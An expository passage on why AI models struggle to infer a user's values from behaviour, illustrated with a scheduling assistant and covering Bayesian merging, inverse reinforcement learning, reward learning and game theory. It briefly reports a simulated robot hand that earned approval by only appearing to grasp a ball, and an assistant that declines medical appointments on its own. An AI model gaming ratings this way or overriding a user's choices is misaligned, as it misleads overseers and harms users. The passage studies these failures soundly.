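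*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. It is not enough for the assistant to regard every finite record as possible, as an example adapted from Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. If the assistant is certain that each request has an independent two in three chance of acceptance, it regards every finite record as possible. But if the true chance is one in three, the user will almost certainly accept fewer than half of the requests in the long run. The assistant gives that event probability zero, and its predictions never improve.

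A Bayesian reading of the theorem needs no true distribution. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on this reading, one forecaster believes that her forecasts and another's will converge. The paper also recasts the theorem as a betting game, in which a sceptic has an explicit strategy that discredits at least one of the forecasters unless their predictions converge. This version is attractive for predicting people's behaviour, which may not follow any fixed probabilities. However, if the assistant and a colleague who knows the user well keep making different forecasts, the sceptic may discredit the assistant's.

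Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns strong merging, which covers events arbitrarily far in the future, such as the share of all requests the user will ever accept. Assistants rarely need to predict that far ahead. Leike defines weak merging, which covers only the next few observations, and notes that it is sometimes possible when strong merging is not. For example, no single set of beliefs can merge strongly with every fixed acceptance rate, but Laplace's rule, which gives the next acceptance a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k acceptances in n requests, merges weakly with all of them.

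Accurate guesses are even weaker evidence that an assistant's beliefs are correct. If a user accepts one request in three and the assistant believes she accepts one in four, it predicts a refusal every time, as it would if it knew the true rate. It therefore guesses as accurately as possible, even if its probabilities never become correct.

### When the true model is missing

Everything so far assumes that the assistant's prior gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability. If the prior probability is zero, the posterior is zero too, whatever the evidence. Hämäläinen and colleagues consider this kind of misspecification very likely in models of people. It is even harder to avoid when the user is also learning about the assistant, because her behaviour then depends on what the assistant does.

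If the truth is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior normally concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in relative entropy. Suppose that the assistant again considers only the easygoing user, who accepts 90% of afternoon requests, and the reluctant one, who accepts 20%. The actual user accepts 60%. On average, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the easygoing candidate changes by

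0.6 × ln 4.5 − 0.4 × ln 8 ≈ 0.07

with each request. After 1,000 requests, the odds are typically around e⁷⁰, or 10³⁰, to one. The assistant is now practically certain that she refuses one request in ten, when she actually refuses four. If she accepted 57% instead, the average change would be negative, and the assistant would become certain that she refuses eight in ten.

These errors are dangerous because they do not show up in the posterior. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so a probability close to one means only that a candidate has predicted much better than the others. The assistant could detect the error by comparing the predicted refusals with the actual ones, but this check is not part of Bayes' rule.

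When two wrong candidates are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is one half and the two candidate rates lie equally far above and below it. If the assistant's candidates accept 90% and 10% of requests, each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% candidate by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. After 100 requests, an unremarkable split of 55 acceptances to 45 refusals would put those odds at about 3.5 billion to one. With probability one, the assistant will later become just as confident in the other candidate, and it will switch back and forth infinitely often. If it acted on whichever candidate it currently found more probable, it would alternate between accepting almost everything and declining almost everything.

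Candidates can also be right about different parts of a person's life. Suppose one candidate predicts the user's answers to clients with 90% accuracy but does no better than chance on her answers to her family, while a second does the reverse. If she receives a hundred more requests from clients than from her family in one quarter, the odds typically move by a factor of about 10¹⁶ towards the first candidate. When her sister then asks her to come to a hospital appointment, the assistant relies on that candidate, even though its predictions about family are no better than chance. A third candidate that combined the two would solve the problem, but Bayes' rule doesn't add candidates to a class.

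This weakens the appeal to language models. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can plausibly represent something close to a given person's values, but that does not guarantee that the person's actual values have a positive prior. The example of the 60% user shows how confident a learner can become in a model that is only the closest one available.

### A prior over every computable user

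Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious solution in 1964, with a prior that leaves out nothing a computer could generate. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of random coin flips. The Solomonoff probability M(x) of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Shorter programs count for more, but every program counts.

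Suppose requests arrive in a fixed order and a 1,000-bit program reproduces all of the user's answers. M then assigns her sequence of answers a probability of at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, however many she gives. Each time the more probable answer under M is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence falls by at least half. M can therefore make at most 1,000 such errors. The argument is similar to the one for the halving algorithm, with the program's length in place of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

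If the user's answers are partly random, even someone who knew her exact probabilities would make errors. Leike gives a bound on the additional errors that M makes. If the shortest description of her probabilities has K bits, and a predictor that knows them would be expected to make E errors, the expected number of additional errors is at most

K ln 4 + √(2 E K ln 16).

For K = 1,000 and E = 10,000, this comes to about 8,800. If the informed predictor is wrong about one request in ten, it makes 10,000 errors over 100,000 requests, or about twenty years of mail. The additional errors become negligible relative to E only over much longer periods.

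Convergence can also be slow even for a perfectly predictable user, because the probability M gives to the correct next answer approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function does. No program can therefore calculate in advance, for each required level of confidence, when M will reach it and stay there. The bound also depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer can lengthen the description of a user by a large constant, so no guarantee for a finite period holds for every choice.

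M's decisive limitation is that no program can compute it. If one could, some finite program would reproduce the answers of a user who always does the opposite of what M predicts. The number of errors M makes about her could then never exceed that program's length in bits, which contradicts the fact that M is wrong about her every time.

Computable substitutes for M have a weaker guarantee. One is the speed prior, a variant of M that penalizes programs for long running times. Leike shows that if a program can estimate the probabilities of the behaviour in polynomial time, the fraction of the time that the speed prior's predictions about the near future are wrong shrinks to zero.

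Any working system has to approximate Bayesian updating. Standard training of a language model adjusts one set of parameters step by step, without keeping a weight for every candidate hypothesis, so theorems about exact posteriors don't directly apply to it. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate posteriors, but they list efficient estimation and the effect of the networks' errors among the open problems.

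### Actions the system has never tried

If the prior includes the truth and the assistant updates perfectly, its predictions merge with the truth along the sequence of events that actually occurs. But those events depend on what the assistant does. It therefore learns to predict what the user will do if it carries on as it has been, but not necessarily how she would react if it did something new, which it needs to know to adapt.

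Two hypotheses about a user can predict exactly the same answers as long as the assistant forwards every request, yet differ on whether she would be glad or appalled if it began declining some invitations by itself. If the prior odds between them are 99 to one, they are still 99 to one after ten years of forwarded requests. The assistant may predict every answer she gives without having learned anything about whether to take over her replies.

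Leike proves the general version. If an agent's beliefs merge strongly with the truth while it follows a certain policy, its estimate of how well that policy will do becomes correct. But the agent may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take, like the route-finding agent that never tried the better top route.

A deliberately bad prior makes the problem worse. Leike's "dogmatic prior" pairs each possible environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives it no further reward once it deviates. For the assistant, the chosen policy might be to forward everything. Suppose the twins have 99% of the prior, ordinary users have 1%, and the best possible outcome is worth 1. Replying without forwarding then has an expected value of at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.01. As long as the assistant expects more than that from forwarding, it will keep forwarding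 and never see anything that could distinguish a twin from an ordinary user.

This prior gives every environment in the class, including the true one, a positive probability. It therefore satisfies the premise about the prior in the "by construction" argument, yet the agent never learns what it needs to know to act well. Nobody would choose such an extreme prior on purpose, but the ordinary odds of 99 to one in the simpler example were just as immovable.

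The forwarding assistant is merely unhelpful, but an assistant that is too optimistic about an untested action is more dangerous. If it is 99% sure that the user would be happy for it to decline medical appointments, it may start declining them, and her reaction will correct its belief only after she has lost an appointment.

Deliberate exploration can supply the missing evidence. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a candidate at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that candidate were true, and then draws again. Leike proves that the value this agent achieves converges to that of the best policy. But the best policy is judged from the agent's current situation, so an opportunity the agent has already destroyed no longer counts against it. In environments with traps from which there is no recovery, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will vanish.

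If two models of a user's values predict the same behaviour in response to every action the system could take, even unlimited exploration cannot distinguish them, so the user's reward function is unidentifiable.

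## Why predicting behaviour does not identify values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard formal approach to inferring what someone wants from what she does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an agent learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is to work out which reward function would explain observed behaviour.

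A state is a situation the user can be in, and a policy is a rule that gives her action in every state. A perfect user model reproduces her policy exactly. For the scheduling assistant, such a model would be a correct list of the user's answers to every possible request. Even with that list, the assistant may not know what she values. Some of the ambiguity about her values is harmless, and some comes from observing too few situations and disappears as the assistant observes more. The ambiguity that comes from human irrationality remains however much the assistant observes.

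### Rescaling and too few situations

Suppose first that the user always acts in her own best interest. If every outcome's score doubles, or rises by ten points, her best action in every situation stays the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this change to counting in cents instead of dollars, and argue that an observer loses nothing by ignoring it. They also set aside the reward function that scores all outcomes equally, which is consistent with any behaviour because it gives the user no reason to avoid any action.

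The ambiguity that matters in practice arises when two different reward functions recommend the same actions in every situation observed so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and the path crosses square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, but less. Its behaviour after the walls are moved can distinguish these explanations. In one altered maze, it prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that it values y and gives some information about how much it values y relative to x.

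An observer who can design the environments freely needs few of them. The observer first uses pairwise choices to find the agent's best and worst outcomes. For each remaining outcome, the observer then offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. An outcome that is as good as a 70% chance of the best is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can contain a separate test for every outcome, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the tolerated error. For 1,000 outcomes, about ten rounds find the best, ten more find the worst, and another seven, each halving the range of possible values, measure all the others to within 1% of the scale.

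Values inferred from behaviour in a single environment can still have large errors. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in ten-by-ten mazes where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. When they inferred the agent's values from one maze, at least one square was off by more than 5, even with their best choice of maze and settings.

### Unknown irrationality

These results don't apply to the employee who accepts her director's seven o'clock calls because she sees no way to refuse. If the assistant watched her in more situations, it would learn more about what she accepts, but it would still need to know when her acceptance reflects what she wants.

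Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is her reward function R. The other is her planner p, which stands for everything that leads from her values to her actions, including habits, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy:

p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know π perfectly already, so watching more behaviour would teach them nothing. The remaining task is to split π into its two parts.

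Behaviour alone does not restrict the reward function R. For any R, some planner produces the observed policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The director's call shows how different the compatible pairs of planner and reward function can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What would serve this reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, always picks the highest score | 1 for the answer she actually gives, 0 for any other | Accepting the call |
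| Anti-rational, always picks the lowest score | The same scores with the sign reversed | Declining the call, and every other meeting she accepts |
| Indifferent, follows fixed habits whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Mostly rational, but unable to refuse the director | Negative for early calls | Finding a way out of the call |

All four pairs predict that she accepts. A friend of hers would probably choose the last pair, but her record of answers does not favour it over the other three.

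Nor can Bayes' rule choose between them without help. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The calculation can't begin until somebody supplies P(p), the prior over ways of being rational or irrational. Once they have, every compatible pair predicts the same answers, so further answers never change the odds between pairs. The assistant that forwards every request had the same problem with hypotheses about actions it never tried, but trying new actions doesn't help here because π already covers the user's response to them.

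An assistant that cannot identify a user's values risks a large loss. Suppose accepting a call is worth either 1 or −1 to the user, declining it has the opposite value, and the assistant cannot tell which is which. Always accepting or always declining risks a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin cuts the expected loss to 1 whichever is true, and no strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of the same form by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

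### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists routinely prefer the simpler one. The obvious response to the table is therefore to look for the simplest pair of planner and reward function that produces the user's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

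Suppose the shortest program for the user's policy has 1,000 bits, and an instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 10. Any compatible pair must then have at least 990 bits, because adding the instruction to it gives a program for the policy. The indifferent pair consists of the policy and a command to ignore the reward. If that command also takes 10 bits, the pair has 1,010, at most 20 more than the shortest compatible pair. A similar construction gives short programs for the rational and anti-rational pairs in the table.

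A realistic account of the user is probably longer, because it has to specify where her choices depart from her interests, and by how much, in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle which choices are rational. If the realistic pair were 100 bits longer than the indifferent one, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the indifferent pair by about 10³⁰ to one.

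That the realistic pair is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments and say that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem. But a second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

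−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a realistic pair of planner and values explains the user's behaviour, so does a pair with the opposite planner and the opposite values. The second pair is longer by at most a couple of negations, and an instruction to pick the lowest score is no longer than one to pick the highest. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to believe that the user has the values in the realistic pair rather than the opposite ones.

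Complexity depends on the programming language, and the true pair would have the shortest code in a suitably contrived language, but designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise long running times, and show that these do not rule out versions of the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair.

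### Slightly wrong assumptions about choice

In practice, researchers choose a planner and hope that it is close enough. The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which better options are more likely but mistakes happen. If v is how much better accepting a request is for the user than declining it, then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), so v = ln(P(accept) / P(decline)).

Suppose she accepts 90% of coffee invitations and 99% of medical appointments. The formula gives values of about 2.2 and 4.6, so an appointment seems to be worth roughly two coffees, and an assistant using these values would give up an appointment to save three coffees. Now suppose she also presses the wrong button once in a hundred replies, whatever the request. The estimated value of a coffee rises only slightly, to about 2.3. But the slips alone could account for every refused appointment, so the data no longer put any upper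 limit on what an appointment is worth. For any given value, the two models of choice predict acceptance rates within one percentage point of each other, but only the first implies that the assistant should give up the appointment.

Systematic errors in a user's choices can reverse the sign of the value inferred from them. If the user accepts 60% of early calls, a noisy-rationality model gives those calls a value of about 0.4. But if she accepts 30% of all early calls out of politeness, without considering them, she accepts only 43% of the rest, which gives a value of about −0.3.

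A different error comes from treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, but in the second it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

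Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this confusion can be harmful, even though an assistant that values the means would still be doing things the person approves of. We can read the states as waiting for a client, preparing a proposal and signing a contract. A day of waiting scores 0, preparation scores −1 and a signature scores 200. Suppose the client has a 1% chance of becoming available on each day of waiting. Preparation and signing then take a day each, and the wait begins again. A full cycle lasts 102 days on average and scores 199, or about 1.95 a day.

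Suppose the learned reward function gives preparation a score of 2 instead of −1, an error of three points on a scale that runs to 200. Staying in preparation forever then earns a learned reward of 2 a day, while completing the cycle earns (2 + 200)/102, or about 1.98 a day. The assistant therefore prepares forever, and the user's true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible result in this example.

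A common method of training reward models can produce this kind of error. People compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the stretch with more reward. But people also consider what a stretch leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by their long-run consequences, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of the two. In the contract example, a mixture of 98% reward and 2% long-run value still keeps the assistant in preparation.

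Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. They expect similar failures wherever valuable outcomes are hard to revisit and an unpleasant step towards them is easy to repeat. Much office work has both features, but nobody has shown how often learned reward functions fail this way in such work.

### Ratings from someone who has been misled

Direct ratings avoid the need to infer approval from behaviour, but they reflect what the rater believes happened. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp.

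*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating an evaluator's approval as approval of the behaviour she believed she saw. If the system knows that she thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, her approval is good evidence that she wants the ball grasped. Without a model of her beliefs, the system would take the same approval as evidence that she wants the hand in front of the ball.

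In this model, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each weighted by how much she likes it. She rates the outcome on the features she believes are present. Suppose the scheduling assistant tells its user about each meeting it declines, and she cares about two features: the time saved and whether a colleague was offended. She gives 3 points when she believes that declining saved an hour and offended nobody, and −5 when she believes it saved an hour and offended someone. The difference gives offence a weight of −8, even if she was wrong about whether anyone was offended. But if every report leaves her believing that nobody was offended, her ratings contain no information about that weight.

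Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when the feature combinations the person believes are present span all the combinations that can occur. Their result assumes a known list of the features the person thinks in, which they admit nobody has. They relax this assumption to require only a model that can represent everything the true belief model can. They suggest building such models from large neural networks but leave the experiments to future work. Reward models that pool many raters would need a belief model for all of them.

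### Stating the assumptions openly

The impossibility result does not rule out learning values. People judge each other's wishes every day, often agree, and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be using shared assumptions beyond the evidence and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values are plausible. One example, "Nobody consistently chooses what she likes least", removes the anti-rational pair from the table. Another, "People find it hard to refuse their superiors", favours the last pair over the first.

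The online essay *Figuring out what Alice wants* defends this approach with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and expect to win, because she judges Bob's hand by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, because she judges his hand by his confidence. Her call fits both explanations, although they involve opposite rewards.

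The essay argues that watching Alice on other occasions, such as when she has glimpsed Bob's cards, reveals what she wants only because we assume she is a normal human being. We can describe an agent who loves Bob yet behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. Such an agent would be strange, but calling it strange is already a normative assumption. The essay concludes that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes extracting the assumptions that people already make about one another.

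One commenter objects that those assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. The essay's author concedes this, but thinks both problems can be solved if the observer can look inside the process that produces the behaviour. For example, two programs could play Alice's hand identically while one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner, and anyone who read the code could tell them apart.

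The theorem does not apply to this approach, because it concerns policies alone. For humans, though, the approach requires deciding which brain processes count as the person's own judgement of better and worse. The same commenter notes that someone imagining a friend's view also has the friend's preferences represented in her head, and doubts that neuroscience will soon be able to distinguish these from her own. For now, then, a designer has to write the assumptions down and defend them. This is more practical than leaving them implicit in a formula for noisy choice, because the user can object that she accepts the director's calls for a different reason.

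### Choosing the tasks

Once a designer has assumed a planner, more varied evidence becomes valuable. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person has the same private values across a series of tasks, each with its own known reward. For example, a driver parks to reach the shops but also cares about not boxing in her neighbours.

If the system can choose the tasks, it can vary the known reward until the person's choice changes. For example, it could measure how much a user dislikes a seven o'clock call by offering her different sums to take it. If she accepts £40 but not £20, the smallest sum she would accept lies between the two, and each further offer can halve the range. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to estimate the person's rewards to within ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because each demonstration can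 test every outcome at once.

The theorem assumes that the person acts optimally. If the user would accept the director's call without pay because she is afraid to refuse, the method treats the call as no burden to her. Better tasks remove the ambiguity that comes from observing her in too few situations, but they leave it unclear how her values lead to her choices.

### Intervening instead of observing

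*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between watching and experimenting to biased users. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results by Thompson sampling. In scheduling, this means she keeps trying different kinds of meeting to find out which are useful. The observer sees her choices, but not how the meetings went or how she thought they went.

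Their negative result concerns a static bias, which distorts her perception in the same way whatever she believes. Let μ be the chance that a certain kind of meeting is useful, u the chance that she recognises a useful meeting as useful, and v the chance that she mistakes a useless one for useful. She then learns as if the chance were

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If 80% of project review meetings are useful and a biased user overlooks a quarter of the useful ones, she concludes that 60% are useful. An unbiased user whose meetings are useful 60% of the time would make each choice with the same probability, however long the record. In simulations with 10,000 histories for each kind of user and up to 800 choices per history, three classification methods identified the biased user with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than guessing. An observer that also saw how the meetings turned out could tell the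 two kinds of user apart.

The positive result concerns confirmation bias, in which a user is more likely to misread a failure as a success the more she already believes in the option. The observer intervenes by making the chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and switches to another, but a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two types became distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choice, and after 27 when it intervened only on choices the user made freely. One more choice would then identify the user's type about 95% of the time if both types were equally common. The proved worst case was 260 rounds. Letting users choose freely took more rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1.

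The bias in that test was extreme. With Biechy and colleagues' settings, the biased user at first registered only about one failure in 3,600. The intervention also worked for considerably weaker biases, but as the bias weakened, the two users' choices became more alike, until 600 rounds were not enough to tell the users apart.

Forcing failures does not reveal every static bias either. A user who overlooks some successes but never invents one perceives a forced failure the same way as a user who sees outcomes accurately, so her reaction does not reveal the bias. The paper does not establish whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, or which interventions would reveal the remaining static biases. None of the experiments involved people. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 consecutive failures would be too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate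 outcomes.

A scheduling assistant could use milder interventions, such as suggesting to the director that the call move to ten o'clock or asking whether attendance is optional. If the user starts declining once the director has said that nobody minds, fear of refusing becomes a more plausible explanation for her earlier acceptances. But that inference also requires assuming that the director's remark changed the pressure on her and not her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes her answers in both circumstances, and the anti-rational pair fits them all. Interventions help Biechy and colleagues because the researchers compare only two specified kinds of user. Interventions narrow a set of candidates that somebody has already restricted, and interpreting the results requires assuming that the experiment itself doesn't change what the user wants.

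### Knowing enough for the decision at hand

An assistant may not need the whole reward function. Amin and colleagues also study a version of their problem in which tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The assistant proposes what to do, and the person corrects it whenever its proposal is worse than her own choice by more than ε. If the same task keeps returning, one correction is enough, because the assistant can repeat the corrected behaviour without learning why it was right.

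For varied tasks, their algorithm keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction shows that the truth lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the algorithm discards the other side. The region shrinks by a guaranteed factor each time, while a small neighbourhood of the truth always survives, which limits the number of corrections. If d numbers between −1 and 1 describe the user's values, there are at most

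2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

of them. With three numbers and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 101. The reward function may still be uncertain after the last correction, but only in ways that have not yet mattered by more than ε.

This bound resembles the mistake bounds for predicting answers, but improves on them by measuring errors by how much worse off they leave the person. It ignores errors smaller than ε, but a single error that it counts can still mean a lost operation. It also requires the user to notice each counted error and demonstrate her truly best choice. Corrections from someone who defers to her director would teach the assistant to defer too.

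Partial knowledge can also support predictions about new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices after a previously unseen change. Their theorems are about AI systems, so applying them to a person is an interpretation. The theorems assume that the agent maximises its expected utility, that its beliefs about the effects of its actions match what happened in the observed environment, and that the observer has a record of the utility.

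Suppose a user works from home on 90% of days, whichever way she takes her calls. On those days, 80% of her video calls go well, but only 30% of her phone calls do. Her company then requires everyone to work from home. The record doesn't show how her calls on the other 10% of days would have gone at home. Even if all of them would have failed by video, she must expect at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of video calls to go well. Even if all of them would have succeeded by phone, she can expect at most 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1, or 37%, of phone calls to go well. The assistant can therefore rule out her choosing the phone.

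If she had worked from home on only 40% of days, video might be as low as 32% and the phone as high as 72%, so the record would rule out neither. Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact for changes of this kind, so if the test does not exclude a choice, some set of beliefs consistent with the record would lead the agent to make it. If the agent learns of a change whose nature is unspecified, the record rules out no choice, however long it is.

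The bounds also depend on seeing how well things went for the person, but a calendar shows only what she agreed to. The bounds widen if the observer has an imperfect measure of her utility, and disappear if nothing is known about how that measure relates to her utility. To apply the bounds to the director's early calls, a designer would first have to assume something about how often an accepted call was good for her.

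## People who respond to the system and change because of it

Most of the results so far assume a fixed target, but users notice that the assistant is learning. A user who would have accepted a Friday meeting may decline it so that the assistant stops offering Fridays, so her answer depends on how she thinks the assistant will react. She may also get used to the kind of week the assistant arranges and come to prefer it, in which case the assistant has changed the preferences it was trying to learn.

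### How much adaptation a user model allows for

Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, sort user models into four levels, according to how adaptive they assume the user to be:

1. The designer fixes the model in advance, and it learns nothing from the interaction.
2. The model learns a profile of the user but treats her as reacting passively to whatever she sees. Most recommender systems work this way.
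3. The model treats the user as someone who plans, but who takes the system to be an unchanging part of her surroundings. Inverse reinforcement learning belongs here.
4. The model treats the user as someone who plans and who knows that the system learns from what she does.

Under a level 2 model, the user declined the Friday meeting simply because she didn't want it. A level 4 model can allow for the possibility that she declined it to tell the assistant something about Fridays, but only if it includes a model of how she sees the assistant.

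Çelikok and colleagues tested the difference with a simplified game of Twenty Questions. Ten people each played 20 target words with two versions of a system, which tried to identify the word by asking whether other words were relevant to it. One version assumed that players simply reported relevance, while the other assumed that they anticipated its next question and chose their answers to steer it. Players did noticeably better with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small. The researchers had also told the players to help the system, so the results don't show how well such a model would work with a user who had reasons to mislead it.

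Level 4 also leads to a regress, because the user's model of the assistant includes the assistant's model of her, which includes her model of the assistant, and so on. Game theorists have studied whether two parties in this position can learn to predict each other.

### Learning to predict someone who is also learning

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player will do, possibly at random, after every possible history of play. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who each start with a prior over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule, and always choose what is best for them given their beliefs. They proved that if each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (the "grain of truth" condition), then with probability one the players learn to predict one another, which is a case of merging of opinions. Their play also comes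 close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

The condition can be hard to meet, even though any positive probability will do. Each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the others, so the class of strategies that the players consider possible has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For each round t, their class contains the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that starts defecting only after the other player defects. The best response to any beliefs about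 this class is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That response is itself in the class, so the players have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside the class and the theorem no longer applies.

John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 that this conflict between learning and optimising is common. Suppose a salesman phones the user once a day, in the morning or the afternoon, and the assistant can screen her calls during only one of the two. The assistant wants to screen his call, and he wants to get through. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as −1, this is the game of matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is for both sides to choose by tossing a fair coin each day.

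Suppose each side believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and at first considers every bias equally likely. After six morning calls in ten days, the assistant puts the chance of a morning call at 7/12, or 58%, so it is certain to screen the morning. The salesman thinks he faces a coin, so he gives that choice a probability between 0 and 1. Over time, each side is certain to choose the morning on some days and the afternoon on others, which a coin with a fixed bias cannot do. Neither side's prior includes the other's actual strategy, so neither prior contains a grain of truth.

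An outside observer could easily miss the failure. Foster and Young point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that this kind of learning brings the long-run frequencies close to the equilibrium. Someone who only counted the calls would see about half of them in the morning, as the theory predicts, even though neither party could predict the other's next move.

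### Why good predictions undermine themselves

Nachbar's argument concerns Bayesian players, but Foster and Young prove a stronger result that covers every way of learning from the other player's past actions. In their version of matching pennies, each payoff of 1 or −1 changes by a small random amount before play begins and then stays fixed. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each knows only the changes to their own payoffs. Both are perfectly rational, observe every past action and value later payoffs less than earlier ones, by any amount. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the other player's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

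By the theorem, if the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to an equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see when both sides care only about the next day. Suppose both forecast each other well. If the salesman is certain to phone in the morning, the assistant forecasts this and screens morning calls. But he forecasts the screening and phones in the afternoon instead, so the assistant's forecast was wrong. The same problem arises whenever both sides' choices are certain, so at least one side must be choosing at random.

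A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose getting through in the morning is worth 1.03 to the salesman, getting through in the afternoon is worth 1, and a screened call costs him 1. If q is his forecast of the chance that the assistant screens the morning, he is indifferent only when

1.03(1 − q) − q = q − (1 − q),

which requires q to be exactly 203/403, or about 0.504. His forecast depends on the record of past days, and only finitely many records are possible by any given day, so only finitely many forecasts are possible too. The chance that payoffs drawn from a continuous range make one of them exactly right is zero. On almost every day, therefore, somebody's forecast is badly wrong.

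Foster and Young show that patient players cannot avoid this by following elaborate conditional plans that are predictable without being random. One side's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can secure roughly zero by tossing a coin every day, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to win much more than zero. But if one side were almost certain to choose the morning tomorrow, the other could win about 1 tomorrow and toss a coin from then on. Both sides must therefore randomise for many days in succession, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

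The theorem depends on perfect rationality. It doesn't cover a salesman who picks at random whenever the two options seem about equally good, and most people probably behave more like him than like Foster and Young's players. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts. But there the failure has only some positive probability, which may be tiny, because it comes from the chance that the payoffs resemble those of matching pennies.

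Failing to predict someone needn't be harmful, either. An assistant that tosses a fair coin each day needs no model of the salesman to screen half of his calls on average, whatever he does. It is more worrying when a user has reason to outguess her own assistant, for example because she once told it to block work calls after eight and now wants to take one.

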